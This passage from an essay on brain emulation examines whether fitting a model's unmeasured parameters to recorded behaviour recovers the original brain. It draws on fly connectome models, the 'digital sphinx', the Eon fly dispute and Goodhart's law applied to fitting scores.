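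Gutenkunst and colleagues think a model can be useful even when its parameters are loosely constrained. Their main example is a 48-parameter model of how rat cells respond to growth factors, which Kevin Brown and colleagues had fitted to 68 data points from 14 experiments. After the fit, every parameter was uncertain by more than a factor of 50. The model still made precise predictions about how the cells would respond to interventions, and experiments confirmed some of them. The predictions could be precise because the fit had constrained the combinations of parameters that mattered.

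They then compared the fit with direct measurement. One of the predictions depended on 24 of the parameters, and an experimenter would have had to measure all 24 to within 25% to make it about as precise as the fit did. If the experimenter measured 23 of them precisely but knew the other only to within a factor of 1,000, the prediction became too vague to be useful for about 18 of the 24 possible choices of that parameter.

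A brain's parameters compensate for one another, and fitting is one way to restore that balance when some of them have not been measured. This is the best argument for behavioural fitting. An emulation with thousands of accurate measurements and a few bad guesses could behave worse than one whose parameters were adjusted together until the whole worked, so measuring more parameters may not always make an emulation safer.

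The argument has limits, though. The growth-factor prediction concerned the same signalling network as the data, with one branch blocked. *Analyzing the Functional Properties of the Creatine Kinase System with Multiscale 'Sloppy' Modeling* warns that equally good fits can lead to different predictions about new experimental situations. Gutenkunst and colleagues put little value on any prediction from a single best-fitting setting. They run many settings that fit the data and trust a prediction only if nearly all of them agree, whereas a running emulation has only one setting.

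### Thousands of networks trained on the same tasks

Artificial networks allow a more direct test of how much a target determines, because researchers can train as many as they like and examine every connection. Huang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained 3,400 of them. A recurrent network feeds its activity back into itself, as brain circuits do, so it can hold information over time. The networks learned one of four tasks:

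- remembering the last signal on each of several channels
- comparing two pulses separated by a delay
- producing a sine wave of a requested frequency
- keeping track of a position from a stream of speeds and directions

For each version of a task, the team trained 50 networks from different random starting weights. They then measured how much the networks differed in weights, dynamics and behaviour. For the weights, they compared connection strengths after reordering the neurons to match as closely as possible. For the dynamics, they compared the rules governing how each network's activity changed from moment to moment. For behaviour, they ran the networks on trials or delays twice as long as those in training and measured how much their errors varied.

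| Change | Differences in dynamics | Differences in weights | Differences in behaviour on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | fall | rise | fall |
| More feature learning | fall | rise | rise |
| Larger network | fall | fall | fall |
| Regularisation | fall | fall | fall |

When the team made tasks harder by adding channels, lengthening the delay or requiring a second output, the networks' dynamics became more alike. Philosopher Rosa Cao and neuroscientist Daniel Yamins had predicted this, reasoning that there are fewer ways to perform a harder task. The result is encouraging for behavioural fitting, since reproducing a person's conversation is far harder than any of these four tasks. If the same is true of emulations, those fitted to enough behaviour might work in much the same way even though their individual synapses differed.

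The results for feature learning are less encouraging. Feature learning is the degree to which training reshapes a network's internal representations instead of using the random ones it started with. More of it made the networks' dynamics more alike on the trained task but their behaviour more varied on longer trials, so similar dynamics under familiar conditions did not guarantee similar behaviour under new ones. The team suspects that the networks had overfitted, or adapted too closely to the training trials.

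The other two changes, regularisation and larger size, helped at all three levels. Regularisation here means adding a penalty to the loss for complicated connections, so that training removes connections the task does not need. Increasing size helped when the researchers held the strength of feature learning constant. Enlarging an ordinary network also reduces feature learning, which can make the dynamics less alike.

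These small networks learned to perform a task, with no individual brain to copy and no measured wiring, and the study compared them only with each other. Fifty emulations fitted by the same team with the same equations could agree closely yet all differ from the original person, for instance because the equations left out a chemical signal that the person's brain used.

### How much information behaviour contains

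A rough count suggests how far behaviour could determine a human brain's parameters. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, surveyed studies of many human activities and estimated that behaviour carries about 10 bits of information a second, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. An expert typist, for example, presses about ten keys a second, but English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit. Over 70 years of 16-hour days, this comes to

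10 bits/s × 3,600 s × 16 h × 365 days × 70 years ≈ 1.5 × 10¹⁰ bits

The brain has 86 billion neurons. At about 2,000 synapses each, a rough and fairly low estimate, it has about 1.7 × 10¹⁴ synapses, or more than 11,000 for every bit of behaviour.

A record of B bits can take at most 2ᴮ forms, so it can sort the possible parameter settings into at most 2ᴮ groups. Even if every synapse had only two possible strengths, there would be 2 to the power of 1.7 × 10¹⁴ settings. A complete record of a lifetime's behaviour could determine the equivalent of about one synapse in 11,000. An actual project would have a much shorter record. A thousand hours of recordings would contain about 36 million bits.

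The figure of 10 bits a second depends on what one counts. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds* (2026) explains that it covers choices that change the outcome of a task, such as which key a typist presses, and leaves out small variations in how the finger moves. For speech, *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison* (2025) cites about 13 bits a second for the words and 39 for the sounds. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026) summarises an objection from Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, who accept a low limit for deliberate thought but argue that the unconscious control of movement carries far more information.

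Their point could raise the total considerably, but a person would still have to produce over 100,000 useful bits every waking second for 70 years to supply one bit per synapse. Much of the extra information would also be about muscle control. A detailed record of how someone walks might help modellers fit the spinal cord and cerebellum but reveal little about whether the person keeps promises.

The count's more serious weakness is that it treats every synapse as unknown. In an emulation, the scan would supply the wiring and, through synapse sizes, many of the strengths. The remaining parameters need not be independent either, since cells of the same type might share values. Suppose, for illustration, that a brain has 5,000 cell types, each with 100 unmeasured parameters shared by all its cells. Specifying each value to one part in a thousand takes about 10 bits, so the whole set would take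 5 million bits. A thousand hours of behaviour contains seven times as many.

Sharing therefore removes the shortage of bits, at least in theory. The parameters may still not be identifiable, because the bits can be repetitive or irrelevant to them. For example, recordings of a million steady inputs contain plenty of bits but still leave w and g unknown. Counting bits can therefore only rule out records that are too small.

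It is also unclear how closely cells of the same type share values. The severalfold differences in crustaceans were between the same neuron in different animals, so a value measured in one brain may be wrong for another. Bernard thinks it plausible that even neighbouring cells in one person's cortex look identical but use different sets of ion channels to reach the same result. If so, giving them shared values would make the model easier to fit but less accurate.

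Measured wiring helps most when the strengths of the synapses are known too. In *Degeneracy Explains Diversity in Interneuronal Regulation of Pattern Separation in Heterogeneous Dentate Gyrus Networks*, Saini and Narayanan (2025) simulated 20,000 versions of a circuit in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory. The versions differed only in the strengths of their synapses. The circuit's job is to turn similar inputs into clearly different outputs, which helps keep similar memories apart. Only 47 versions did this well, so the wiring alone was far from enough. Those 47 had widely different synaptic strengths, so good performance did not reveal the strengths either. If modellers could infer each synapse's strength from its size, most of this ambiguity would disappear.

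A brain scan reveals more about synapses than about the ion channels in neurons' membranes, so the membranes would remain a problem. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* tested 100 versions of the pyloric circuit that had different parameters but similar rhythms. The rhythm tolerated changes to the synapses better than changes to the neurons' own ion channels. If the same is true of human circuits, behaviour depends more sensitively on the parameters that a scan leaves out. That would make them easier to identify from behaviour, but mistakes in them would also distort behaviour more.

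Stiefel and Brooks (2019), in *Why is There No Successful Whole Brain Simulation (Yet)?*, count the lack of constraints on parameters among the main obstacles to simulating whole brains. They point to the stomatogastric ganglion and the worm *C. elegans*, which researchers still do not completely understand despite very thorough study, mainly because their parameters vary and change. Eve Marder, one of the scientists behind the 20-million-circuit study, is more pessimistic. In Nautilus' *The Big Problem with Big Science Ventures*, she predicts that a bottom-up simulation will be "as complex as the biological system, but wrong", because its builders will have to make up many details. Her main concern is that such a model would not help anyone understand the brain. A copy could be useful without being understood, but it would still have to get the details that affect the person's behaviour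 right.

### Which degeneracies are harmless

Many details may not affect what the person does, and nobody needs to recover those. If several parameter settings match the original's behaviour in every situation the emulation might meet, choosing among them makes no difference to how safe the emulation is. The dangerous settings match the original in every situation where someone recorded its behaviour, but differ in others that the emulation might meet. Fitting to the recorded behaviour can't rule these settings out, because they have the same loss as the good ones.

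Some degeneracies are harmless for mathematical reasons. The order in which software lists the neurons has no effect on what they do, for example. In the model neuron, if C were unknown too, doubling C, g and w together would leave the voltage exactly the same for every possible input, fast or slow:

2C · dV/dt = −2gV + 2wr

No voltage recording could reveal which version was correct, and as long as the parameters stay fixed, no one would need to know.

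Learning can make two previously indistinguishable neurons behave differently. Suppose an experience adds 1 to the strength of the synapse, w. A neuron with w = 2 would then respond 50% more strongly to steady input, while a neuron with all three parameters ten times as large would respond only 5% more strongly. To keep the degeneracy harmless, the modellers would have to scale the learning rule as well, but a scan doesn't measure the plasticity rules. For an emulation that goes on learning, A has to include situations it meets after years of new experience.

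In the simpler case of the two neurons that agreed only on steady inputs, the difference is serious only if the neuron receives fast signals. In a person, a comparable parameter might set how strongly stress hormones affect the circuits for self-control. Recordings from calm interviews would barely constrain it, although it could greatly change how the emulation behaved in an emergency.

A parameter that does not affect behaviour in any situation cannot make an emulation dangerous to others. It might still matter to the emulation, if different settings produced the same behaviour but different experiences. Behavioural data could not show whether they do, even in principle.

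Nobody can run a human emulation under every plausible setting, but modellers could look for harmful degeneracy as Gutenkunst and colleagues recommend, by collecting many settings that fit the recordings and checking whether they produce the same behaviour in new situations. Finding enough of these settings would be hard. Gonçalves and colleagues report that their method works poorly above about 30 parameters, and that it is difficult to rule out a separate group of good settings that the search missed.

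Agreement among the emulations would also be weaker evidence than disagreement, because they would all share the same equations. Gutenkunst and colleagues note that adjusting the parameters of a model with one signalling pathway can sometimes make it fit data from a system with two. Every well-fitting version of such a model might make the same wrong prediction about what happens when one of the real pathways fails.

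## Experiments in which fitted models did and did not recover the biology

In small animals, researchers can check whether fitting finds the right parameters by comparing the model with recordings from real neurons. The results so far are mixed. One team trained a model of the fruit fly's visual system to detect motion, and the model's neurons responded much as the fly's do. Another team connected a simulated worm nervous system to a simulated fly body and got the body to walk like a fly.

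### A fly visual system trained to detect motion

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, modelled the part of the fly's brain that detects movement. The fly's eye has much the same circuit behind each of its 700 to 900 facets, so the team took wiring that electron microscopy had revealed in a few places and repeated it across the model. This gave 45,669 neurons of 64 types, with about 1.5 million connections. The strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i was

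w_ij = α × σ × N_ij

The formula resembles the one in Shiu and colleagues' fly-brain model. The synapse counts N_ij come from microscope images, and the signs σ come mostly from data on the transmitters and receptors each cell type produces. But this formula has a separate α, the strength of a single synapse, for each of the 604 pairs of connected cell types, whereas Shiu and colleagues fitted one scale factor for the whole brain.

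Training also fitted a time constant and a resting voltage for each cell type. There were 65 of each, counting one very large cell type as two because its parts work independently. In all, the model had 734 fitted parameters, whereas a network of this size with no wiring data would have had about 2.2 billion. Training could strengthen or weaken the connections copied from the fly, but it couldn't add new ones or turn an inhibitory connection into an excitatory one.

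The team used no recordings from neurons to fit these values. They fed the model clips from an animated film and used gradient descent to train it to estimate how each part of the picture was moving. A small extra network, the decoder, computed this estimate from the activity of the model's neurons. The decoder received only one instant of activity at a time, so it could not detect motion by itself, and the modelled neurons had to compare past with present.

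The target was the true motion in the film, not a fly's behaviour, so this is not strictly behavioural fitting. As in behavioural fitting, though, the team chose the parameter values according to the model's output.

The team trained 50 models and compared the ten that did best at the task with recordings from 26 earlier studies. For 32 cell types, experimenters already knew whether the cell responds more strongly when the light gets brighter or when it gets dimmer. The models' median prediction was right for all 32, and the best single model was right for 30. In the models, as in the fly, the two known classes of motion detector, T4 and T5, responded to the direction of motion, while the cells that provide their input did not. The models also made some errors, such as Tm4 cells responding the wrong way to brief flashes.

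Much of the model's accuracy came from the wiring. When the team used random values in place of the trained ones, the model still predicted the preferences for bright or dark accurately, but its predictions about the direction of motion were poor. When they trained the model with data on which cell types connect, but not which individual cells do, its predictions of neural activity were also poor. Training therefore improved on what the wiring alone could predict, but only when the wiring was detailed.

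### Models that worked backwards

The 50 models did not all arrive at the same solution. In a real fly, the T4c cells respond to upward motion. The trained models fell into three groups:

| What T4c cells responded to | Average error on the task |
|---|---|
| Upward motion, as in the fly | 5.297 |
| Downward motion | 5.316 |
| No particular direction | 5.357 |

The group with the correct cells did best, but the backwards group did only 0.4% worse, presumably because the decoder trained along with the models and could learn to read their T4c cells as signalling downward motion. In these models, Mi4 and Mi9, two of the cell types that inhibit T4c, had also swapped their preferences for bright and dark.

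The degeneracy described in the previous section appears here in a model with only 734 free parameters and most of its structure measured. Across the 50 models, those with lower task error tended to have more realistic motion detectors, with a correlation of 0.60. Task error was therefore a useful guide, but a modeller who trained only one model could easily have ended up with a backwards one. A recording from a single cell type would have exposed the mistake. Lappalainen and colleagues found that keeping only the models with correct T4c cells was enough to get Mi4 and Mi9 right as well.

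Still, the best-scoring group had largely recovered the fly's own mechanism, which counts against the gap-filling argument's premise that training on function tends to produce whatever mechanism works, biological or not.

### Why sparse wiring helped

Most neurons in a brain connect to only a small fraction of the others. Lappalainen and colleagues suspected that this sparseness had helped, because a sparse network has fewer unknown connection strengths and probably fewer ways to perform a given task. They tested the idea on artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits, where they knew every parameter.

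Researchers built 25 networks at each level of sparseness to stand in for real brains. They copied only the wiring of each network, trained the copy on the same digits, and checked whether its neurons responded like those of the original. The typical correlation between matching neurons was 0.85 when 10% of the possible connections were present, but only 0.38 when 80% were. If the copy also started with rough estimates of the connection strengths, the correlation stayed above 0.9 at every level of sparseness.

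The fly model falls between these two conditions, because synapse counts give the relative strengths of connections between the same two cell types but not their absolute strengths. The experiment adds a reason to measure synapse sizes as well as wiring for a human emulation. It is an optimistic test, though, because the copies used exactly the right equations. The fly model leaves out electrical synapses and neuromodulation, and covers only one of the visual system's many functions.

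The researchers also knew in advance that the circuit detects motion. That task is easy to specify and score, and the correct answers for film clips are known. No one could write an equally good training task for the circuits behind a person's loyalty or judgement, so a project would have to fit those circuits to records of what the person did.

### A worm's nervous system in a fly's body

Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, matched recorded behaviour directly. They joined the connectome of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons and no legs, to a physics simulation of a fly's body. The signal travels in a loop:

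1. In the fly's body, 148 sensors report the angles of the legs and body, and how fast these are changing.
2. Software rescales the readings, mixes them in fixed random proportions and feeds the mixtures to the worm's 82 sensory neurons. It takes no account of whether a neuron detects touch, chemicals or something else in a real worm.
3. Activity spreads through the worm's nervous system. Synapse counts set the strength of each connection, and the sending neuron's transmitter sets its sign.
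4. A decoder reads the activity of the worm's motor neurons, compresses it into 16 numbers, and converts those into forces for the 42 actuators that move the fly's six legs.
5. The physics simulation works out how the body moves, and the sensors report the new angles.

The team trained only the decoder, using reinforcement learning with the recorded leg movements of real walking flies as the target. The worm's connection strengths and the random mixing of the sensor readings stayed fixed. The finished model walked very realistically, with the right joint angles and coordination between the legs.

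Brunton and colleagues call the model scientifically meaningless. A fly has more motor neurons for its legs alone than a worm has neurons in its whole body. They conclude that reinforcement learning can fit a flexible network to complicated behaviour even when the biology built into the model is wrong, and that a model combining an accurate brain with an accurate body is still meaningless if the connection between them is unrealistic.

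They add that training the worm's synapses or cells "would only deepen this problem". They did not test this, but the reasoning is clear. The sphinx at least contains an intact model of a worm's wiring, with strengths based on a worm's synapse counts. Also adjusting those strengths to make the fly walk better would have replaced values based on a worm with values chosen to move a fly's legs. The walk might have improved while the worm model became less accurate.

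Training inside the modelled nervous system made the model of the fly's visual system more accurate, so such training is not always harmful. In that case, the wiring came from the animal that performs the task, and the model was trained to do something the circuit does in life.

### What the reviewers objected to

The journal eLife published *The digital sphinx* in August 2026 with an editors' assessment and three public reviews. The editors judged the evidence for the basic claim solid but asked for more analysis. *The digital sphinx* says that a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's, since all the learning happened in the decoder. One reviewer pointed out that the team had not tried this, and suggested shuffling the connectome or replacing it with another simple system.

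Without that comparison, nobody knows whether the worm's wiring helped. Two reviewers noted that worms move rhythmically too, by wiggling, so their nervous system may contain circuits that are good at producing rhythms. The decoder might have used a real worm rhythm to drive the fly's legs, in which case the model would be a poor emulation of a fly but not quite meaningless. Brunton and colleagues attribute the regular cycles in their worm neurons to input from the sensors, which tracked the regular movement of the legs. That explanation makes a special role for worm circuits less likely but does not rule it out.

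Walking may also be an unusually easy test. One reviewer suspected that the worm's connectome would do worse at visual navigation or at keeping track of a direction, and another said that the paper should have measured how complex its task was. A human emulation would have to match a person's conversation, memory and decisions, which are much less repetitive than walking. The sphinx shows that the wrong brain can produce realistic walking, but not that it could reproduce everything a person does.

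The same reviewer who questioned whether the model was meaningless also asked how the team could have discovered that it was bad if they had not known from the start. If they had used a fly's brain and connected the sensors properly, the model would have walked just as well, and its walk would not have shown whether the brain was working correctly. The builders of a human emulation would have the same problem.

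### The "uploaded" fruit fly

Brunton's team began work on the sphinx in December 2025. They hurried to finish it after the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. In the video, from early March 2026, the fly walks to some food, stops to clean dust off itself, and eats, while an animation of an active fly brain runs alongside.

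Michael Andregg, Eon's chief executive, then announced in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026) that the company had uploaded a fruit fly, which he described as "a real uploaded animal" with 91% behavioural accuracy. He did not explain the figure in the announcement, but Shiu's brain model had matched the same share of experimental results in 2024, before Eon attached it to a body. Andregg also wrote that a successful human upload would be aligned because it would have the person's own values and moral intuitions. This is the safety argument for emulation, and the fly was supposed to be the first step towards such an upload.

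Eon Systems' technical post two days later, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), was more modest. Eon had combined existing models, using Shiu's model as the brain and feeding it activity from the visual model by Lappalainen and colleagues. Eon called this activity somewhat "decorative" because it hardly affected the fly's behaviour.

Every 15 milliseconds, software read the activity of a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain towards the body. A real fly has more than 1,000 of these neurons. Two of those the software read steered the fly, and another set its forward speed. Controllers already trained to imitate walking flies then calculated the leg movements. Eon's staff chose the links between neurons and commands by hand, and described their choices as somewhat arbitrary. They compared the descending neurons to a car's steering wheel and pedals,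 which let an observer predict the car's path without modelling its engine.

*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* replies that the most lifelike parts of the video came from the controllers. It notes that a real fly uses about 15,000 neurons in its nerve cord to turn the brain's commands into steps, and that Eon's model contains none of them. The video would have looked much the same if the brain had been replaced by a short script that made the fly groom if there was dust, feed if there was sugar, and otherwise walk.

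Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* makes a similar criticism and adds that the environment was so simple that there may have been only one sensible thing to do at each moment. A body that can already walk can also hide a brain model's mistakes, because it turns badly timed commands into normal steps. The foundation argues that a proper test would examine activity inside the brain, for example to see whether the model has the internal compass that a real fly uses to track its heading.

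Srinivas Turaga, who helped build the visual model, told The Transmitter that any random network connected to the body this way might produce a walking fly. Philip Shiu, who now heads engineering at Eon, agreed that the result was not a full copy and suggested calling it a digital twin or an embodied model. Andregg replied to the critics that uploading comes in degrees.

Accounts differ on how much Eon trained. The Transmitter reports that the company used reinforcement learning to join the parts, whereas Eon's post describes hand-chosen links and existing controllers. On either account, training, rather than the connectome, produced the walk. This criticism applies to the video, not to the earlier tests of Shiu's brain model against real flies.

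Hobbyists produced more demonstrations after researchers released a male fly connectome that includes the nerve cord, connecting it to video games and robots. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined the demonstrations with published code and found that most did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. In some, the makers had trained a flexible network on top of the connectome or trained the connectome itself, which Mineault said made the connectome "beside the point". The fly model that seemed to play the rhythm game Beat Saber had been trained on one song and could not play others.

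### Does the real wiring matter?

Shuffling the wiring, as the reviewer suggested for the sphinx, would also be a good test of other models. Dhiman (2026), in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, shuffled the wiring of the 734-parameter fly visual model to test whether the real wiring made it easier to learn to report the direction of a moving edge.

At first, the real wiring seemed to help. After five training steps, the loss was 0.514 with the real wiring and 0.698 with random wiring. But both networks had started from parameters already trained on the real wiring, which gave it an unfair advantage. When Dhiman started both networks from scratch, the random one did better by 0.002. The real wiring still produced a little less neural activity, which could have been a sign of efficiency.

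The random wiring had also changed how many connections each neuron had. Dhiman therefore tried a shuffle that takes two connections, a→b and c→d, and swaps their endpoints to give a→d and c→b, so every neuron keeps its original number of inputs and outputs. With this shuffle, the difference in activity also disappeared. Over five shuffled networks with three starting points each, the average loss was 0.5155 for the real wiring and 0.5172 for the shuffled wiring, a gap much smaller than the variation between runs.

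This result covers only one task with 12 stimuli, and training stopped after 5 or 10 steps, whereas Lappalainen and colleagues trained for about 250,000. The networks may have learned almost nothing by then. A decoder that always output (0, 0) would have scored 0.5 if the software averaged the error over the two coordinates of the direction, as is common, or 1 if it summed the error, as in the paper's formula. The careful shuffle also made only 250,000 swaps, which could move at most a third of the connections.

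More importantly for emulation, Dhiman measured how well the networks learned, not whether their neurons responded like a fly's. A shuffled network might learn the task just as fast while the wrong cells detect motion. The study therefore doesn't bear on the main finding of Lappalainen and colleagues, but it does show that an apparent benefit of real wiring can come from comparing networks with an unfair starting point.

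With full training and a different task, the real wiring did better than a shuffled version. In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used the fly's whole-brain connectome to control a simulated fly. They trained the model first to imitate an existing walking controller and then by reinforcement learning. On the sharpest turns in the comparison, the fly's heading was off by an average of 8.3 degrees with the real wiring, 13.6 degrees with wiring shuffled to keep each neuron's number of connections, and 13.9 degrees with an ordinary neural network that had more parameters.

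This result is good evidence that a fly's wiring is useful for controlling a fly, but weak evidence that the model works as a fly's brain does. Jin and colleagues trained a network that feeds in sensory input, another that moves the legs, a rule for updating the neurons, and a set of values for every neuron. They describe the resulting activity as consistent with experiments but did not test it cell by cell.

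A model may score well on walking even if many of its synapses have the wrong sign. Jin and colleagues treated the transmitters glutamate and histamine as excitatory, while Lappalainen and colleagues treated both as inhibitory, with a few exceptions. Both models include the visual system, so at least one of them must have the wrong sign for whole classes of cells there. Yet Jin and colleagues' walking model performed well, and it still beat the shuffled networks when they removed the signs and synapse counts. Lappalainen and colleagues' visual model, by contrast, needed correct signs to predict which cells respond more strongly to bright stimuli and which to dark.

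### Where the fitted parameters are

The models differ in what their builders measured, what they trained, and what they checked afterwards.

| Model | Taken from the animal | Trained | Target of training | Compared with individual neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly visual system | Fly wiring, synapse counts, most signs | 734 cell and synapse parameters, and a decoder | Motion in film clips | Yes, using 26 studies |
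| Digital sphinx | Worm wiring, synapse counts, signs | A decoder from worm neurons to fly legs | Movements of walking flies | No |
| Eon's fly | Fly wiring, synapse counts, signs | Controllers for the body | Movements of walking flies | Not in the embodied model |
| Whole-brain walking model | Fly wiring, synapse counts, signs | Input and output networks, an update rule, values for every neuron | An existing controller, then task rewards | Not cell by cell |

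Counting the fitted parameters in the nervous system would be especially misleading for the sphinx, which has none there. It would rate above the visual model by that count, because all of its training took place between the brain and the body. Each of the visual model's 734 fitted values describes a type of cell or connection that exists in the fly, so an experimenter could in principle measure it and check whether training got it right. But the weights in the sphinx's decoder don't correspond to anything in a worm or a fly.

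A human emulation would need a connection to a body or a voice, which a brain scan alone would not supply. Suppose its builders trained a language model as a decoder, turning rough activity in the emulation's speech areas into fluent sentences in the person's style. The sentences might sound thoughtful and kind because the language model had learned to write that way, even if the emulated brain was badly wrong. Giving the decoder too little information to do the task by itself, as Lappalainen and colleagues did, reduces this risk. But their backwards models show that even a limited decoder can hide a mistake.

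The visual model is convincing mainly because its builders tested it on recordings they had not used in training. They also chose their ten best models by performance on the film clips, so the recordings remained an independent test.

The builders of a human emulation would have few such recordings, but they could run the control that the sphinx lacked. They could fit the unmeasured parameters of a different person's brain scan to the original person's behaviour, using the same procedure and interface. If the stranger's brain matched that behaviour equally well, the emulation's match would be no evidence that it had preserved the original person.

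## What goes wrong when a behavioural score becomes the target

The modellers could overestimate how good their copy was even if the original's own brain scan matched the recorded behaviour far better than a stranger's did. When several parameter settings tie for the lowest loss, the modellers cannot tell which one is right. The setting they choose may also owe part of its score to luck, or to errors that cancel out in the tests, in which case the emulation is less like the original than the score suggests. This can happen even when one setting beats all the others.

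The overestimate is a case of Goodhart's law, under which a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once someone optimises it. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. For example, a school that drills pupils on old exam papers may raise their marks more than their understanding.

The goal for an emulation is fidelity, meaning how closely it would match the original in every situation it might meet. The score is how closely it matches in the tests, so a lower loss means a higher score. A perfect score would rule out any gap in behaviour if the tests covered every possible input and the score captured everything about the response, but no real set of tests comes close. A history of just 40 yes-or-no events can take about a trillion forms, and a person's reaction to the next event may depend on all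 40 events. People also vary from day to day, so a single recording of what someone did doesn't show how likely they were to do it. Someone also has to decide which features of behaviour to count.

### Picking the luckiest candidate

Suppose modellers build 1,000 candidate emulations with different parameter settings and score each one on the same tests. Each score is the candidate's fidelity plus some noise:

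score = fidelity + noise

The noise might come from the recordings. If the person slept badly before an interview, a candidate that is slightly too irritable will match that interview better than its fidelity warrants. Assume that fidelity and noise are independent, and that each follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1.

The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is, on average, 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score is about 3.24 × 1.41 ≈ 4.6. The winner probably had both high fidelity and good luck. Because the two vary equally, each accounts for half of the score on average, so the winner's expected fidelity is only about 2.3.

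Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. When both averages are 0, it becomes

expected fidelity = score × Var(fidelity) / (Var(fidelity) + Var(noise))

where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation.

| Candidates | Average winning score | Expected fidelity of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
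| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 |

Testing more candidates still improves the winner's fidelity, but it also increases the amount by which the winner's score overestimates that fidelity. A fresh set of tests with its own noise would reveal the overestimate, because the winner among the 1,000 candidates would score only about 2.3 on it.

Better data also help. If the noise came from the person's varying moods, averaging the tests over nine separate sessions would cut the variance of the noise to one ninth. The best of 1,000 candidates would then score about 3.4 and have an expected fidelity of about 3.1. But the modellers would need to have recorded those sessions while the person was alive, because running the emulation more often averages out only the emulation's own randomness.

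Gradient descent can fit noise too, although it does not choose from a list. Each step improves the match to the recordings, including their chance features. Gao and colleagues treat such overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law in which the proxy is the score on a finite sample.

The score has remained useful so far because normally distributed errors are rarely huge. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) finds only a very weak form of the law when errors follow this distribution. It also shows that if very large errors are common enough compared with very large differences in the quality we want, the highest-scoring options can get worse as their scores rise.

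More searching could do harm if the scoring program is faulty. Suppose a bug adds 20 points to one candidate in 10,000, regardless of fidelity. With 1,000 candidates, the bug will probably affect none, and the winner's expected fidelity is about 2.1. With 100,000 candidates, it will affect about ten, and one of those will almost certainly win. The winner's expected fidelity is then about 1.1, whereas without the bug it would have been 3.1.

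### A fit that covers for a missing synapse

Noise-free recordings can also mislead. Suppose a neuron in the original's brain receives two inputs, through synapses of strength 3 and 1, and its response is the sum of whatever arrives. The scan misses the weaker synapse. It shows the stronger one but not its strength, so the modellers have to fit that number.

In all the modellers' recordings, the two inputs fire together and the neuron's response is 4. They therefore set the visible synapse's strength to 4, and the emulation matches every recording exactly.

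| Which inputs fire | Original | Emulation with the true strength, 3 | Emulation with the fitted strength, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Only the visible one | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Only the missed one | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The true strength matches behaviour less well than the false one in the only situation the modellers recorded. Fitting has made the emulation right when both inputs fire but wrong when only the visible one fires. When only the missed input fires, the emulation outputs 0 with either strength, because it has no synapse for that input to adjust.

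Unlike the neuron with unknown synaptic strength and leak, where the true values were among those that tied for the best score, this model scores better with a wrong value than with the true one. More recordings of the same situation would only make the modellers more confident in the wrong value.

The inputs do not have to fire together every time. If they have a mean of 0, equal variance and a correlation of 0.9, the best-fitting strength is 3.9, and the emulation accounts for 98.8% of the variance in the neuron's response. A modeller could easily mistake the remaining 1.2% for noise.

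If the modellers had measured the visible synapse and kept its strength at 3, the emulation would have scored worse, accounting for 93.5% of the variance, but the larger mismatch might have led someone to look for the missing synapse. Measuring a parameter therefore supplies one correct value and also prevents the fitting process from changing that value in a way that hides a mistake elsewhere.

In a whole brain, the missing part could be a slow chemical signal that the equations leave out. Suppose this signal makes a person more cautious when tired. If the interviews all took place in the evening, fitting might make the emulation permanently cautious, so that it would match the interviews well but be too cautious in the morning.

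### What the score leaves out

The loss in the Stroop example compared only average reaction times. An emulation that named the wrong colours would still have had a perfect score if its average times were correct. So would one that took 640 milliseconds on half of the clashing cards and 840 on the other half, since its average would still be 740.

Nobody would make the first mistake in practice, because wrong answers are easy to notice and count. Deciding what else belongs in the score is harder. A program that compares transcripts misses tone of voice and hesitation, and one that also counted pauses might still miss what the person chose not to mention. Fitting does not constrain these features unless they depend on something the score does include, and it may make them less accurate if that improves the match.

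Neuroscientists face this problem with recordings of brain activity too. They often rank artificial neural networks by how accurately a simple statistical model, usually a linear one, can predict real neurons' activity from each network's activity. In *Maximizing Neural Regression Scores May Not Identify Good Models of the Brain*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2024) describe a case in which the best-scoring networks did not match key properties of the brain circuit. They argue that the method favours whatever suits linear regression, and that the field adopted predictive accuracy as a proxy without settling what makes a model good.

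The paper is an opinion piece that criticises one family of scores, and a different measure of brain activity might have ranked the networks more sensibly. Still, the paper shows that modellers can't avoid the problem just by fitting to neurons instead of behaviour.

### The usual classification

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four ways in which optimising a proxy can fail:

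- Regressional: the proxy is the goal plus some error, so choosing a high score also selects for error.
- Extremal: optimisation leads to unusual cases, where the proxy and the goal no longer go together.
- Causal: the proxy and the goal are correlated, but raising the proxy does not raise the goal.
- Adversarial: someone, or some system, manipulates the proxy for purposes of its own.

Picking the luckiest of 1,000 candidates is a regressional failure. The missing synapse is mainly a causal failure, because strengthening the visible synapse improves the match without restoring the cause of the original's response. A score that leaves something out can fail in more than one way. The omission may be harmless among ordinary candidates, which resemble the original in most respects, but serious when a long search finds a very unusual one.

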